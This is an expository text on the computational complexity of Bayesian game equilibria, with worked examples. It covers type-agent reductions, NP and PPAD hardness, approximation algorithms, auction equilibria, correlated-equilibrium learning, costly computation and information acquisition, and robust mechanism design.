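A pure strategy assigns one action to each type, without randomising, so a player with 10 types and 3 actions has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pure strategies. Two such players have about 3.5 billion pairs of strategies, and a table of both players' payoffs for every pair holds about 7 billion numbers. Giving each player an eleventh type makes the table nine times as large. Adding a third player with 10 types and 3 actions to the original game raises the number of strategy combinations to about 200 trillion.

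Nearly all of the table is repetition. What a player earns as type 4 does not depend on what the same player would have done as type 7, yet the table lists type 4's payoffs again for each of the 19,683 ways of filling in the other nine types. Selten's idea of treating every type as a separate player removes the repetition. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, write it out for two players. Suppose player 1's type t takes action a and player 2's type s takes action b. The payoffs from this pairing are

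- for type t: p(s | t) × u₁(a, b; t, s)
- for type s: p(t | s) × u₂(a, b; t, s)

Each type chooses one action, plays it against all ten types of the other player, and receives the sum of the ten payoffs. These payoffs already include the conditional probabilities, so the sum equals the type's expected payoff in the original game. Types of the same player don't play each other. The new game has 20 players with 3 actions each. Its 100 pairings each have 9 combinations of actions, with 2 payoffs per combination, so 1,800 numbers replace the 7 billion.

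In the example of the two firms whose costs are usually alike, a high-cost firm believes with probability 0.8 that its rival has high costs too. Suppose that cutting its price earns a high-cost firm 5 if a high-cost rival leaves its price alone, and 2 if a low-cost rival does. In the new game, the high-cost type plays a separate game against each type of rival, and these payoffs become 0.8 × 5 = 4 and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If both types of rival leave their prices alone, cutting its price earns it 4.4 in total, which is its expected payoff in the original game. The weights 0.8 and 0.2 account for the correlation between the firms' costs.

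With more than two players, the method stays this simple only if each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each involve only one rival. Otherwise the computer needs payoffs for every combination of all players' types and actions. For six players with ten types and three actions each, that is 30⁶ = 729 million combinations, with six payoffs per combination.

In the smaller game, each type can find its best reply to a fixed strategy by comparing its three actions, which takes 90 multiplications. Checking whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium therefore takes 1,800. Finding an equilibrium is harder.

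### Equilibria without randomising

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how hard they are. NP contains yes-or-no questions where a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". PPAD contains searches for something that must exist because it lies at the end of a path. A computer can follow the path step by step, but the path may be exponentially long. PP contains questions about whether more than half of a huge number of possibilities meet some condition. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers doubt that fast methods exist for the complete problems of any of these classes, though the evidence is weaker for PPAD than for NP.

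Some Bayesian games have no pure equilibrium. In the entry game where 20% of potential entrants are strong, for example, the players must randomise. *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, proved that deciding whether a Bayesian game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even for symmetric games with two players. In an ordinary game the question is easy, because a computer can check every cell of the payoff table. The Bayesian game with ten types can be described by 1,800 payoffs and a prior, but a table of its strategies has 3.5 billion cells.

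Conitzer and Sandholm also showed that finding a good equilibrium is hard in ordinary games, which are Bayesian games with one type per player. In their proof, they build a game from a logical puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each of which is met by any one of certain settings. If two players name settings, such as "x₃ is true", that do not contradict each other, each gets n − 1. A player can instead challenge a condition, and then gets 0 if the other player's setting meets it and n if it does not.

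If the other player names the n settings of a correct solution equally often, at least one of them meets any given condition. A challenge then has an average payoff of at most n − 1, so neither player gains by making one. If the settings leave some condition unmet, challenging that condition always has a payoff of n, so naming those settings is not an equilibrium. The high-payoff equilibrium therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution. The game also has an equilibrium in which both players choose a safe action and earn almost nothing, so a fast method for finding even a roughly best equilibrium would solve the puzzle.

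Pure equilibria are not much easier to find if players accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no type can gain more than a small amount ε by switching. Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč (2011), in *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium*, proved that with payoffs between 0 and 1, finding a pure equilibrium with ε = 0.004 is NP-hard for two players, even if the game is known to have an exact one.

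Their proof depends heavily on correlation between the players' types. If the types are independent, as when all pairs of types are equally likely, Austrin and colleagues give an algorithm that finds an approximate pure equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time whenever an exact one exists. The exponent in a quasi-polynomial running time grows with the logarithm of the game's size. For a game of size n = 1,000, n³ is a billion, while n raised to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, so such an algorithm can still be far too slow to use.

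They also gave evidence that nobody will do much better. Finding a pure equilibrium with an error just under 1/4 is as hard as finding a hidden clique. Among a million people, where each pair know each other with probability one half, the largest group who all know each other will have fewer than about 40 members. In the hidden clique problem, someone secretly picks a somewhat larger group and introduces them all to each other, and the task is to find that group. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), decades of effort have produced no polynomial-time method for groups much smaller than the square root of the population, or 1,000 people in this example.

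### Equilibria that randomise

Every finite Bayesian game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, but finding one is PPAD-complete even for ordinary two-player games. In those games, a computer can find an approximate equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, in quasi-polynomial time. Each player's equilibrium strategy can be replaced by an equal mixture of roughly (log n)/ε² actions sampled from it, where n is the number of actions, so the computer only has to try all such mixtures.

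This method becomes impractical when players have many types. If a player chooses among complete strategies, n is 3¹⁰ for ten types and 3²⁰ for twenty, so log n is proportional to the number of types and the number of mixtures to try grows exponentially. Aviad Rubinstein proved in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) that finding a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is itself PPAD-hard when the allowed error is below some constant, even for two players with a fixed number of actions. His main result concerns polymatrix games, in which each player plays a two-player game with each of several others and must use the same action in all of them. The 20-player game above is a polymatrix game, and a polymatrix game can also be translated back into a Bayesian game by turning its players into types.

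Rubinstein's proof does not give the size of the constant. *Pure-Circuit* (2022) developed a technique for proving hardness with larger, explicit errors. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos report that, by this technique, computing an approximate equilibrium in polymatrix games with two actions per player is PPAD-hard for every error below about 0.088.

Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos approach the limit from the other side. Their algorithm finds an equilibrium with an error of 0.191 in polynomial time, for two-player Bayesian games in which every type has two actions. The types may be correlated, but the prior and payoffs must be written out in full. In outline, it works as follows:

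1. Mark every type as undecided, and assume that it will play its first action with a probability somewhere between 0.191 and 0.809.
2. For each undecided type, work out the smallest and largest advantage that the first action could have over the second. If the first is better throughout the range, the type plays it with probability 0.809 from now on. If the second is better throughout, the type plays that with probability 0.809.
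3. Repeat until no more types can be decided. The rest toss a fair coin.

Suppose the first action's advantage for some type is 0.7 − 0.8x, where x is the probability that an undecided opponent plays its own first action. If x could be anything from 0 to 1, the advantage could be as low as −0.1 and the type would stay undecided. Since x is between 0.191 and 0.809, the advantage is at least 0.05, so the type can choose its first action.

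This is why decided types still play the worse action 19.1% of the time. It costs them at most 0.191, because an advantage is never more than 1. In return, an undecided type faces opponents whose play varies less, so if its advantage can still change sign within their range, the advantage at the middle of the range must be small. With p as the lower limit of the range, it is at most (1 − 2p)/(2(1 − p)), and a type that tosses a coin loses half of that. The two losses are equal when

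p = (1 − 2p)/(4(1 − p)), which gives p = (3 − √5)/4 ≈ 0.191.

If decided types played their better action with certainty, the same argument would guarantee only 0.25.

On a payoff scale of 0 to 1, an error of 0.191 means that no type can gain more than 0.191 by changing its action. An error of 1 allows any strategies, and with two actions, a coin toss by every type guarantees 0.5. In the market-entry example, the firm's payoffs run from −2 to 1, so 0.191 of the scale is 0.57. A firm that enters without having seen anything loses 0.2 on average compared with staying out, which is well below that limit. After seeing a price cut, the firm could still enter more than half the time, even though entering then loses it 1 on average. The best earlier algorithm guaranteed an error of at most 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the improvement is modest.

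Equilibria are hard to compute in ordinary games too. In *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) give the best polynomial-time error as about 0.31 for two players with any number of actions, and 0.5 for three players. The guarantees get worse as players are added, and Deng and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable if PPAD-complete problems take exponential time. In that case, for every fixed error below 1, there is some number of players at which no polynomial-time method works.

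### The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

An approximate equilibrium can limit the error for every type or only the average error over types. With 100 equally likely types, an average error of 0.005 lets one type lose 0.5, so the average version is much less demanding. Rubinstein's hardness result is for the version that limits every type's error. Peng and Rubinstein (2024) noted in *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games* that nobody had shown the average version to be PPAD-hard.

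*Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2015) conjectures that it is hard to find strategies under which nearly all players are close to their best replies. The conjecture is called PCP for PPAD, after the PCP theorem, a similar result about approximate solutions to NP problems. OpenAI announced a proof in a manuscript released on 6 October 2026, but some papers from that month, such as *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), still assume the conjecture.

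The conjecture does affect average errors. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) combines it with the assumption that PPAD problems take exponential time. It follows that "nearly all players" equilibria take exponential time to find in some games where the players form two sides and each player has two actions and at most three opponents. Treating each side as the set of types of a single player turns such a game into a two-player Bayesian game. A small enough average error leaves only a few types far from their best replies, so under these two assumptions there is also some constant average error that no fast method can achieve.

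The numerical bounds stay the same, and neither the 0.191 algorithm nor the 0.088 hardness result depends on the conjecture. The conjecture concerns circuits of simple arithmetic and logical gates whose outputs may feed back into their inputs. It is only that the problem is hard for some positive constants, and Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos still list finding an explicit one as a major open problem. They also proved an upper limit, because a polynomial-time method can satisfy the remaining gates if more than a fifth may fail.

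Related work does not refute the exponential-time assumption for PPAD either. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude reported refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a similar assumption about logical puzzles, using algorithms that slightly reduce the exponent. Deng and colleagues point out that the PPAD assumption already allowed for savings of this size.

### What makes an auction hard

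Auctions show which features of the players' beliefs make an equilibrium hard to compute. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so bidders want to bid less than the item is worth to them. Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If one always bids half their value, the other, with value v, wins with probability 2b by bidding b ≤ 1/2. Their expected gain, 2b(v − b), is greatest at b = v/2. Bidding half is therefore an equilibrium, and finding it takes one line of algebra.

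Few Bayesian games have a formula for their equilibrium. In *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions*, Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2021) studied auctions with many bidders and a fixed list of allowed bids, where two bidders may hold different beliefs about a third. They showed that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even if a small constant error is allowed. They also found a polynomial-time algorithm for auctions where the numbers of bidders and allowed bids are fixed and the beliefs have a simple mathematical form.

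The hardness proof assumes that bidders have different priors, so it left open whether a common prior would make the problem easier. The problem is still hard under a common prior if the bidders' values are correlated. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) showed that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard in this case. *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proved that finding an approximate mixed equilibrium, in which bidders can randomise their bids, is PPAD-complete, even if the only allowed bids are 0, 1/5 and 2/5.

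Chen and colleagues build a circuit out of bidders, in which the probability that a certain bidder bids high represents a number. Small auctions among a few bidders force one such probability to equal the sum of two others, or 1 minus another, and finding numbers that satisfy a whole circuit of these rules is PPAD-hard. Because an auction affects everyone in it, the bidder who represents a result would disturb the bidders who represent the inputs. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues use a copying auction, in which a second bidder imitates the first without giving the first a reason to change. Correlation between the bidders' values connects the small auctions, since each draw of values makes the item worthless to all but a few bidders.

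Computing an equilibrium of a first-price auction becomes easy when bidders' values are independent draws from one continuous distribution that everybody knows. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gave the first polynomial-time algorithms for that case.

| Bidders' values and beliefs | Finding an equilibrium |
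|---|---|
| Independent values, one distribution for everybody | Polynomial time |
| Independent values, different distributions, bidders agree on them | Polynomial time for any fixed error; otherwise open |
| Independent values, bidders disagree about the distributions | PPAD-complete |
| Correlated values, common prior | PPAD-complete; deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard |

Equilibria are even harder to compute when many items are sold at once. In *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity*, Cai and Papadimitriou studied sellers who auction each item separately but at the same time, with each winner paying the second-highest bid. Economists and computer scientists had proposed this format as a simple substitute for auctions in which people bid on bundles. For a broad class of preferences, the bidders in equilibrium get at least half of the greatest total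 value any allocation could give them.

Cai and Papadimitriou proved that finding such an equilibrium is PP-hard. Suppose there are 31 items. For each of the first 30, a rival bids either high or low with equal probability, so there are about a billion (2³⁰) equally likely sets of cheap items. One bidder with complicated preferences buys whatever is cheap. How much the 31st item is worth to this bidder depends on how many of the billion sets meet some condition, and the rival for that item bids very close to what it would be worth if exactly half of them did. To bid correctly, the bidder has to know whether more than half of the sets meet the condition.

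The other bidders all value a set of items at the sum of the items' values. Even checking that a given bid is a best reply is PP-hard, whereas in the two-player game above it took a few hundred multiplications. Finding an equilibrium is still NP-hard if bidders tolerate a small constant error. Correlation does not cause this hardness, because the bidders' types are independent.

### Recommendations and learning

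Players can sometimes avoid this computation by settling for a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately recommends to each player their own action, and no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. A traffic light does this for two drivers at a junction. The mediator's probabilities only have to satisfy linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly by linear programming.

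In a Bayesian game, the definition depends on what the mediator knows:

- In a Bayes correlated equilibrium, the mediator sees everybody's type and recommends actions to suit.
- In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator knows nobody's type and recommends a complete strategy, with an action for every type.
- A coarse correlated equilibrium asks only that no player gains by ignoring the mediator and always using one fixed strategy.

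For a Bayes correlated equilibrium, let σ(a | t) be the probability that the mediator recommends the actions a when the types are t. For every player i, type tᵢ, recommended action aᵢ and alternative action a′ᵢ, the recommendations must satisfy

Σ p(t) × σ(a | t) × [uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ; t) − uᵢ(a; t)] ≤ 0, where the sum is over the other players' types and actions.

The bracket is what the player gains by switching. With two players, ten types and three actions, there are 900 unknown probabilities and 120 of these inequalities, which a laptop handles easily. But the number of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of players. Pathak, Oad and colleagues (2026), in *Game, Set, Quantum*, solved games with two types and two actions per player, where every extra player quadruples the number of unknowns. Ten players needed 1,048,576 unknowns and about 2.9 gigabytes of memory, so fifteen would need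 about 3 terabytes. They also tried to compress the probabilities into a simulated quantum circuit, which had 48 adjustable numbers for eight players. With the circuit, the players' total payoff fell short of the exact optimum, and the gap grew with the number of players.

Players who repeat a game can learn a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. In a standard method called multiplicative weights, a player keeps a weight for every action, raises the weights of actions that would have done well in the last round, and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the player's average payoff after T rounds is at most 2√(ln n / T) below that of the best single action, where n is the number of actions. If all players use this method, the frequencies of their joint actions approach a coarse correlated equilibrium.

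With three actions, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 440 rounds. A player with ten types who treats each of the 59,049 strategies as an action needs about 4,400 rounds, because ln n is ten times as large. Peng and Rubinstein instead keep separate weights for each type. Each type then learns at the same rate whatever the others do, so 440 rounds are enough for any number of types, though each round takes more calculation with more types.

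Learning a full normal-form correlated equilibrium takes much longer. Peng and Rubinstein run several copies of the learning method that restart at different intervals, which takes on the order of ((ln n)/ε²) rounds raised to a power proportional to 1/ε. This formula no longer depends on the number of types, but the error ε is now in the exponent. If the power is exactly 1/ε, reaching an error of 0.5 takes about 20 rounds and reaching 0.1 takes about 10²⁰.

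The result covers games in which everyone moves once. For games with several moves, Peng and Rubinstein proved that the number of rounds any polynomial-time learning method needs must grow faster than every fixed power of the logarithm of the game's size, provided that PPAD has no quasi-polynomial algorithms. This holds even for a coarse correlated equilibrium with a constant error. Known methods reach such an equilibrium in a number of rounds roughly proportional to the size.

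### Whether players will find the equilibrium

Economists use equilibria to predict what people will do, and Conitzer and Sandholm argue that hardness results undermine this. Whether players calculate an equilibrium, guess it or reach it by trial and error, they follow some procedure. If that procedure always took a reasonable number of steps, a computer could imitate it and solve a PPAD-complete problem quickly. So if such problems are hard, players in some games do not reach an equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that, in sufficiently large games, neither naive learners nor game theorists with the best computers will always play one. Cai and Papadimitriou apply the point to auction designers, who rely on good outcomes in equilibrium and so need bidders to reach one.

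Hard games may be rare, however. A hardness proof shows only that no method is fast on every game, and the games in the proofs are often contrived, like the one with bidders wired into a circuit. Conitzer and Sandholm mention algorithms that guess which actions have positive probability and then solve a set of linear inequalities. These need exponentially many guesses on some games but are often quite fast in practice. Many games are also small. A game between two players, each with two types and two actions, has only 16 pairs of pure strategies.

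Players may not have to find the equilibrium themselves. Somebody can publish a rule such as "bid half your value", and each bidder can then check with little computation that following it is a best reply when the others follow it too. Such an equilibrium can persist even if few bidders could have worked it out. But this explains only equilibria that somebody has already found.

Approximate equilibria only partly solve this problem, though they might be good enough where players don't notice or care about small gains. The known fast method for two-action games can leave a player able to gain 0.191 by switching strategies, which most firms would notice. Getting the error below some smaller constant is hard again when there are many types.

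Correlated equilibria are a better candidate for prediction in repeated games, because simple learning rules lead to them and bidders in online advertising auctions could plausibly play 440 rounds. But every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and there are usually many other correlated equilibria, so an analyst who assumes only that players learn in this way can rule out fewer outcomes than one who assumes a Nash equilibrium.

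Learning also requires each player to work out how well other actions would have done. In simultaneous auctions, this is the same calculation that makes finding a best reply PP-hard, and Cai and Papadimitriou warn that it could also undermine learning methods. A bidder who cannot tell whether a different bid would have done better has no reliable way to improve, even if the auction is repeated many times.

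## Paying to think, and rules that make beliefs unnecessary

The equilibria in the last section come from games in which computing doesn't reduce a player's payoff. A bidder who needs a month of computer time to find the right bid may do better with a rough one, but a theory that ignores computing time can't be used to work out when. Some economists and computer scientists have therefore included computation in the game, so that it counts against a player's payoff. Others design rules under which a player does well without any beliefs about the other players.

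### A price on watching

The firm considering entry gains 0.34 on average from seeing whether the incumbent cuts prices in a neighbouring town, so it should watch only if watching costs less than that. If soft incumbents imitate tough ones 80% of the time, the gain falls to 0.04.

The incumbents, however, bluff only if they expect the firm to watch. Suppose again that a price cut costs a soft incumbent 1 and the firm's entry costs it 2, and let watching cost the firm c. If the firm never watches, no soft incumbent has a reason to cut, and watching is then worth 0.52. If the firm always watches and enters when it sees no cut, every soft incumbent cuts, and watching is worth nothing. So the firm has to randomise. It watches half the time, which makes soft incumbents indifferent because 0.5 × 2 = 1, and they cut with the probability r that makes watching worth exactly what it costs:

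0.6 × (1 − r) − 0.08 = c.

| Cost of watching | Soft incumbents who cut | How often the firm watches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | half the time |
| 0.04 | 80% | half the time |
| 0.34 | 30% | half the time |
| more than 0.52 | none | never |

The firm's payoff after costs is 0 in every row. Cheaper watching doesn't help it, because soft incumbents respond by bluffing more.

When the other side's behaviour is fixed and watching it has a cost, the player should stop once further watching is worth less than it costs. Suppose soft incumbents cut with a fixed probability of 30%. If the firm sees no cut in one town, it will enter regardless of what happens in a second, so watching the second is worth nothing. If it sees a cut, watching a second town is worth 0.1. If each town costs 0.2 to watch, the firm should watch only one, however many there are. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) use this argument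 in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. The argument also explains how two people can hear the same evidence and end up disagreeing more. If the early evidence points one way and later, stronger evidence points the other, someone already leaning towards the early view may become sure enough to stop listening, while the other person listens to the end.

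### Choosing a program instead of an action

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) extends Harsanyi's model by making payoffs depend on the complexity of players' computations. In its Bayesian machine games, each player chooses a program, which reads the player's type and returns an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each program and input, such as the program's running time, memory use or length. Player i's payoff is uᵢ(t, a, c), where t lists everyone's types, a their actions and c the complexities of their programs. An equilibrium is a set of programs, one per player, such that no player would do better on average by switching to another.

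In their opening example, a player sees a large odd number and has to say whether it is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and giving up pays $1. If computing is free, the player should always work out the answer. If computing has a cost, then once the number is long enough, that cost exceeds the extra dollar for a right answer, and the player should give up. About 3% of odd numbers just above 2¹⁰⁰ are prime, so always guessing "not prime" would lose about $27 on average.

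In ordinary Bayesian games, a plan that is best before a player learns its type is still best afterwards, for every type with positive probability. This also fails in the example. If the number is prime, the best program for that number prints "prime" without computing anything. A player couldn't know to pick that program in advance, so Halpern and Pass define equilibrium by the average payoff over all types.

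Some machine games have no equilibrium. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass subtract 1 from the payoff of a player whose program always makes the same move and 2 if the program randomises. A mixture of moves never does better on average than the best single move in it, so a player who randomises can gain at least 1 by always making that move. If both players make fixed moves, at least one of them loses or draws and would do better by switching to the move that beats the other's.

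They also describe a version in which the first 10,000 steps of computation are free and only later ones cost anything. A program that tosses fair coins for a limited time can only produce probabilities that are multiples of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but never exactly 1/3, so this game has no equilibrium either. The lack of an equilibrium has no practical importance here, since 10,000 tosses get close enough to 1/3 that no opponent could profit from the difference. It matters in the version with costs of 1 and 2, because if both players randomise, each could gain 1, as much as a win is worth, by no longer randomising.

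Halpern and Pass proved that an equilibrium exists if the players have finitely many types, choose among finitely many deterministic programs, and can randomise among these for free. The last condition fits Aumann's view of randomised strategies, in which players don't actually randomise and the probabilities only describe what others expect them to do.

A payoff penalty for using memory can explain why people cooperate in games where theory predicts they will not. In Halpern and Pass's version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and −3 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets −5. If the game lasts a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout, because nobody can punish a defection in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on. People in experiments often cooperate anyway.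 The strategy tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 but requires keeping count of the rounds. If each round matters δ times as much as the one before, with δ between 0.5 and 1, and the game has N rounds, it is an equilibrium for both players to use tit for tat whenever the memory penalty is at least 2δᴺ. With δ = 0.9, that is 0.24 for 20 rounds and 0.01 for 50.

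Explanations of this sort come too easily, though, because with suitable costs any strategy a computer can follow becomes the best one, as Halpern and Pass concede. They reply that people do keep strategies they know to be imperfect because switching is a nuisance. A better answer is to test the costs separately. For the prisoner's dilemma, they propose showing players a counter of the rounds left. If the players then cooperate less, remembering the number was probably part of the cost.

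### Choosing which problem to work on

In *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (2000), Larson and Sandholm studied players who can compute for free but have limited time. In their example, two delivery companies must each plan routes for their own vans, which is an NP-complete problem. They could save mileage by pooling their deliveries, but planning the joint routes is equally hard. Until a deadline, each company decides at every step whether to improve its own plan, the joint plan or the other company's plan. One company then offers the other a payment to join. If the other refuses, each uses its own plan.

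A company that knows it will receive the offer should work only on its own plan, whatever the other side does, because a better plan forces the other side to offer more. The company making the offer has a harder choice. If both can predict exactly how good each plan will be after a given amount of computing, the proposer should spend all its time on either the joint plan or its own. It should choose the joint plan if that plan's value, minus what the other company could earn alone, is greater than what the proposer could earn alone.

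If progress is unpredictable, the proposer may want to solve the other company's problem. Suppose the joint plan is worth 20, the proposer can earn 4 alone, and the other company can earn either 8 or 12 alone, with equal probability. An offer of 12 always succeeds and leaves the proposer 8. An offer of 8 succeeds half the time and also gives the proposer 8 on average. A proposer who knows what the other company can earn alone offers that amount and earns 10 on average. Working out the other company's routes is therefore worth 2, and the proposer should do it if the time it takes lowers the joint plan's value by less than 2.

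When neither company knows in advance which of them will make the offer, in some cases the only equilibria are ones in which each company randomises what it computes.

### Wanting to know what others know

Players can also pay for facts instead of computation, and what a fact is worth may depend on who else has bought it. Hellwig and Veldkamp (2006), in *Knowing What Others Know*, analysed a game with a very large number of players, such as firms setting prices. Firm i chooses a price aᵢ and loses

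(1 − r) × (aᵢ − s)² + r × (aᵢ − ā)²,

where s is the ideal price given current conditions, which nobody knows at the start, and ā is the average price. If r is positive, firms want their prices to be alike. If it is negative, they want to differ.

Suppose the firms initially believe that s has mean 0 and variance 1, and each can pay to learn s exactly. If a fraction λ of firms buy, knowing s is worth ((1 − r)/(1 − rλ))² to each firm.

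| r | Value if nobody else knows s | Value if everybody else knows s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 2.25 | 1 |

When r is 0.5 and the information costs 0.6, it is stable for no firm to buy it and also for every firm to buy it. If nobody buys, the average price doesn't respond to s, so a firm has little reason to learn s. If everybody buys, a firm that doesn't know s can't match the others. When r is −0.5 and the information costs 1.5, about 45% of firms buy it in the only equilibrium. Hellwig and Veldkamp proved that information becomes more valuable as others acquire it exactly when players want to act alike.

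This produces several equilibria when players must buy a fixed package of information or nothing, but not when each firm does its own research and can choose any degree of precision at a cost that rises smoothly. Public sources bring back the multiple equilibria. If everyone else reads the first ten pages of a newspaper, a firm learns from the tenth page about both conditions and what the others know, but from the eleventh only about conditions. When r is 0.5 and firms have no private information, the eleventh page is worth only a quarter as much as the tenth. Firms therefore tend to stop where the others stop, and many stopping points can be equilibria.

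In economists' models of rational inattention, players also choose what kind of signal to receive, and they pay in proportion to how much it reduces their uncertainty. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The entering firm starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the incumbent's type. Watching one town removes 0.28 bits on average, while learning the type for certain removes all 0.97. At a price of 1 per bit, watching one town gives a net gain of 0.34 − 0.28 = 0.06, and learning the type for certain would give a net loss of 0.37.

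Yang (2015), in *Coordination with flexible information acquisition*, applied this cost to a game where players want to act together, and found that a low cost makes efficient coordination possible but also allows several equilibria. Earlier work on "global games", where each player gets a slightly noisy private signal, had found a single equilibrium with inefficient coordination. Denti (2023), in *Unrestricted information acquisition*, traced the several equilibria to an assumption that players can learn only about the facts. If they can also learn about each other's information, a single equilibrium remains as the cost falls towards zero. In games with two players and two actions, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium, in which each action is the best reply to an opponent who tosses a coin. On good days in the e-mail game, attacking is worthwhile only if the other player attacks with probability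 above 0.6, so the risk-dominant choice is to hold back.

### Deciding how much to decide

Any theory in which thinking lowers a player's payoff faces a regress. A player who wants to do the right amount of thinking has to work out what that amount is, which also takes thought. Halpern and Pass don't lower a player's payoff for the work of finding the best program, and they assume that players know how every program performs. They acknowledge this gap. Letting players be uncertain about running times doesn't close it, because working out the probabilities also takes computation.

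Larson and Sandholm's own results are evidence that the objection matters. They insist on exact solutions because in a game, unlike in a one-person problem, a slightly wrong strategy may give the other side a reason to do something quite different. But the running time of their method for finding the proposer's best allocation of computing time grows as (B₁B₂B₃)^(T²), where T is the number of steps before the deadline and each B is the number of ways one of the three plans can turn out after a further step. With two outcomes per plan, the formula gives about 130 million for three steps and about 4 × 10²² for five, which is far too much computation to be worth doing just to allocate five steps.

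One reply is that players don't work out the best program during the game, but have learned it from long experience or had it designed for them. Halpern and Pass limit their model to settings like these, and add that an equilibrium strategy freely available on a web page takes no effort to adopt, whereas finding a better one does. Another approach, which Halpern and colleagues also review, limits a player's computing capacity instead of penalizing its use. They give a simple family of programs with a limited number of memory states, and prove that its performance approaches the best possible as the number of states grows, provided the world changes slowly enough. A designer can pick one of these programs, which then runs without having to decide whether to compute more.

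Neither reply helps a player who faces an unfamiliar game. For that case, Halpern and Pass sketch a player who understands only a few programs. One of these is "thinking", which the player may run to discover other programs or to estimate their performance better. At every moment the player does the best it can with what it has found so far. Halpern and Pass describe this as work in progress.

In practice, a rough estimate often ends the regress with little computation. The entering firm doesn't need likelihoods to see that watching is worth at most 0.6, the probability of a soft incumbent times the gain of 1 from entering. If watching costs more than that, the firm can decide not to watch after a single multiplication. The objection therefore rules out a perfect balance between thinking and acting, but players can still stop at a sensible point.

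### Auctions with and without beliefs

The rules of a game can sometimes save players the trouble of forming beliefs. Take the first-price auction again, where the winner pays their own bid, but with n bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the others all bid (n − 1)/n of their values, a bidder with value v who bids b beats all of them with probability (nb/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹, and so expects to gain

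(v − b) × (nb/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹.

This is greatest at b = (n − 1)v/n, so it is an equilibrium for every bidder to bid (n − 1)/n of their value. That is half with two bidders and 80% with five. To calculate this bid, a bidder has to know the number of rivals and the distribution of their values, and trust the rivals to do the same calculation. A bidder with value 0.9 who expects one rival but faces four will bid 0.45 instead of 0.72. The lower bid reduces the chance of winning from 66% to 10% and the expected gain from 0.118 to 0.045.

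In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth v to you and the highest rival bid is h. If h is below v, bidding v wins and gains you v − h. Any other winning bid gives the same gain, and a losing bid gives nothing. If h is above v, you can win only by paying more than the item is worth to you. So bidding v is always best, whoever your rivals are and whatever they believe. A strategy that is best whatever the others do is called dominant. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2014) points out that this incentive remains even when other players behave irrationally.

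In this example, both auctions bring in (n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, or 1/3 with two bidders, so the seller loses nothing by sparing the bidders their calculations. A seller who knows the distribution can earn more by refusing bids below 0.5, the minimum given by Roger Myerson's formula for the most profitable auction. This raises the average revenue with two bidders to 0.417. The bidders can still bid their values, so only the seller needs beliefs.

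The economist Robert Wilson argued in the 1980s that trading rules should not depend on what players believe about one another. According to *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012), he thought game theory was strong when it analyses rules that everyone really does know, and weak when it also assumes that everyone knows each player's probabilities about the others. Economists call this view the Wilson doctrine.

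In their 2005 paper *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris asked what a designer must do to get the right result whatever beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs, the players have. Under some rules, which they call ex post implementation, honesty is best for each player at every combination of payoff types, provided the others are honest. A player under such rules needs no probabilities for the others' types. When each player's value depends only on their own information, honesty is then a dominant strategy. Bergemann and Morris proved that if a designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of types, a rule that works under all beliefs exists only if an ex post rule does. The same is true when the players value money in the usual way and the designer can make any payments. This result can fail when the payments have to add up to zero.

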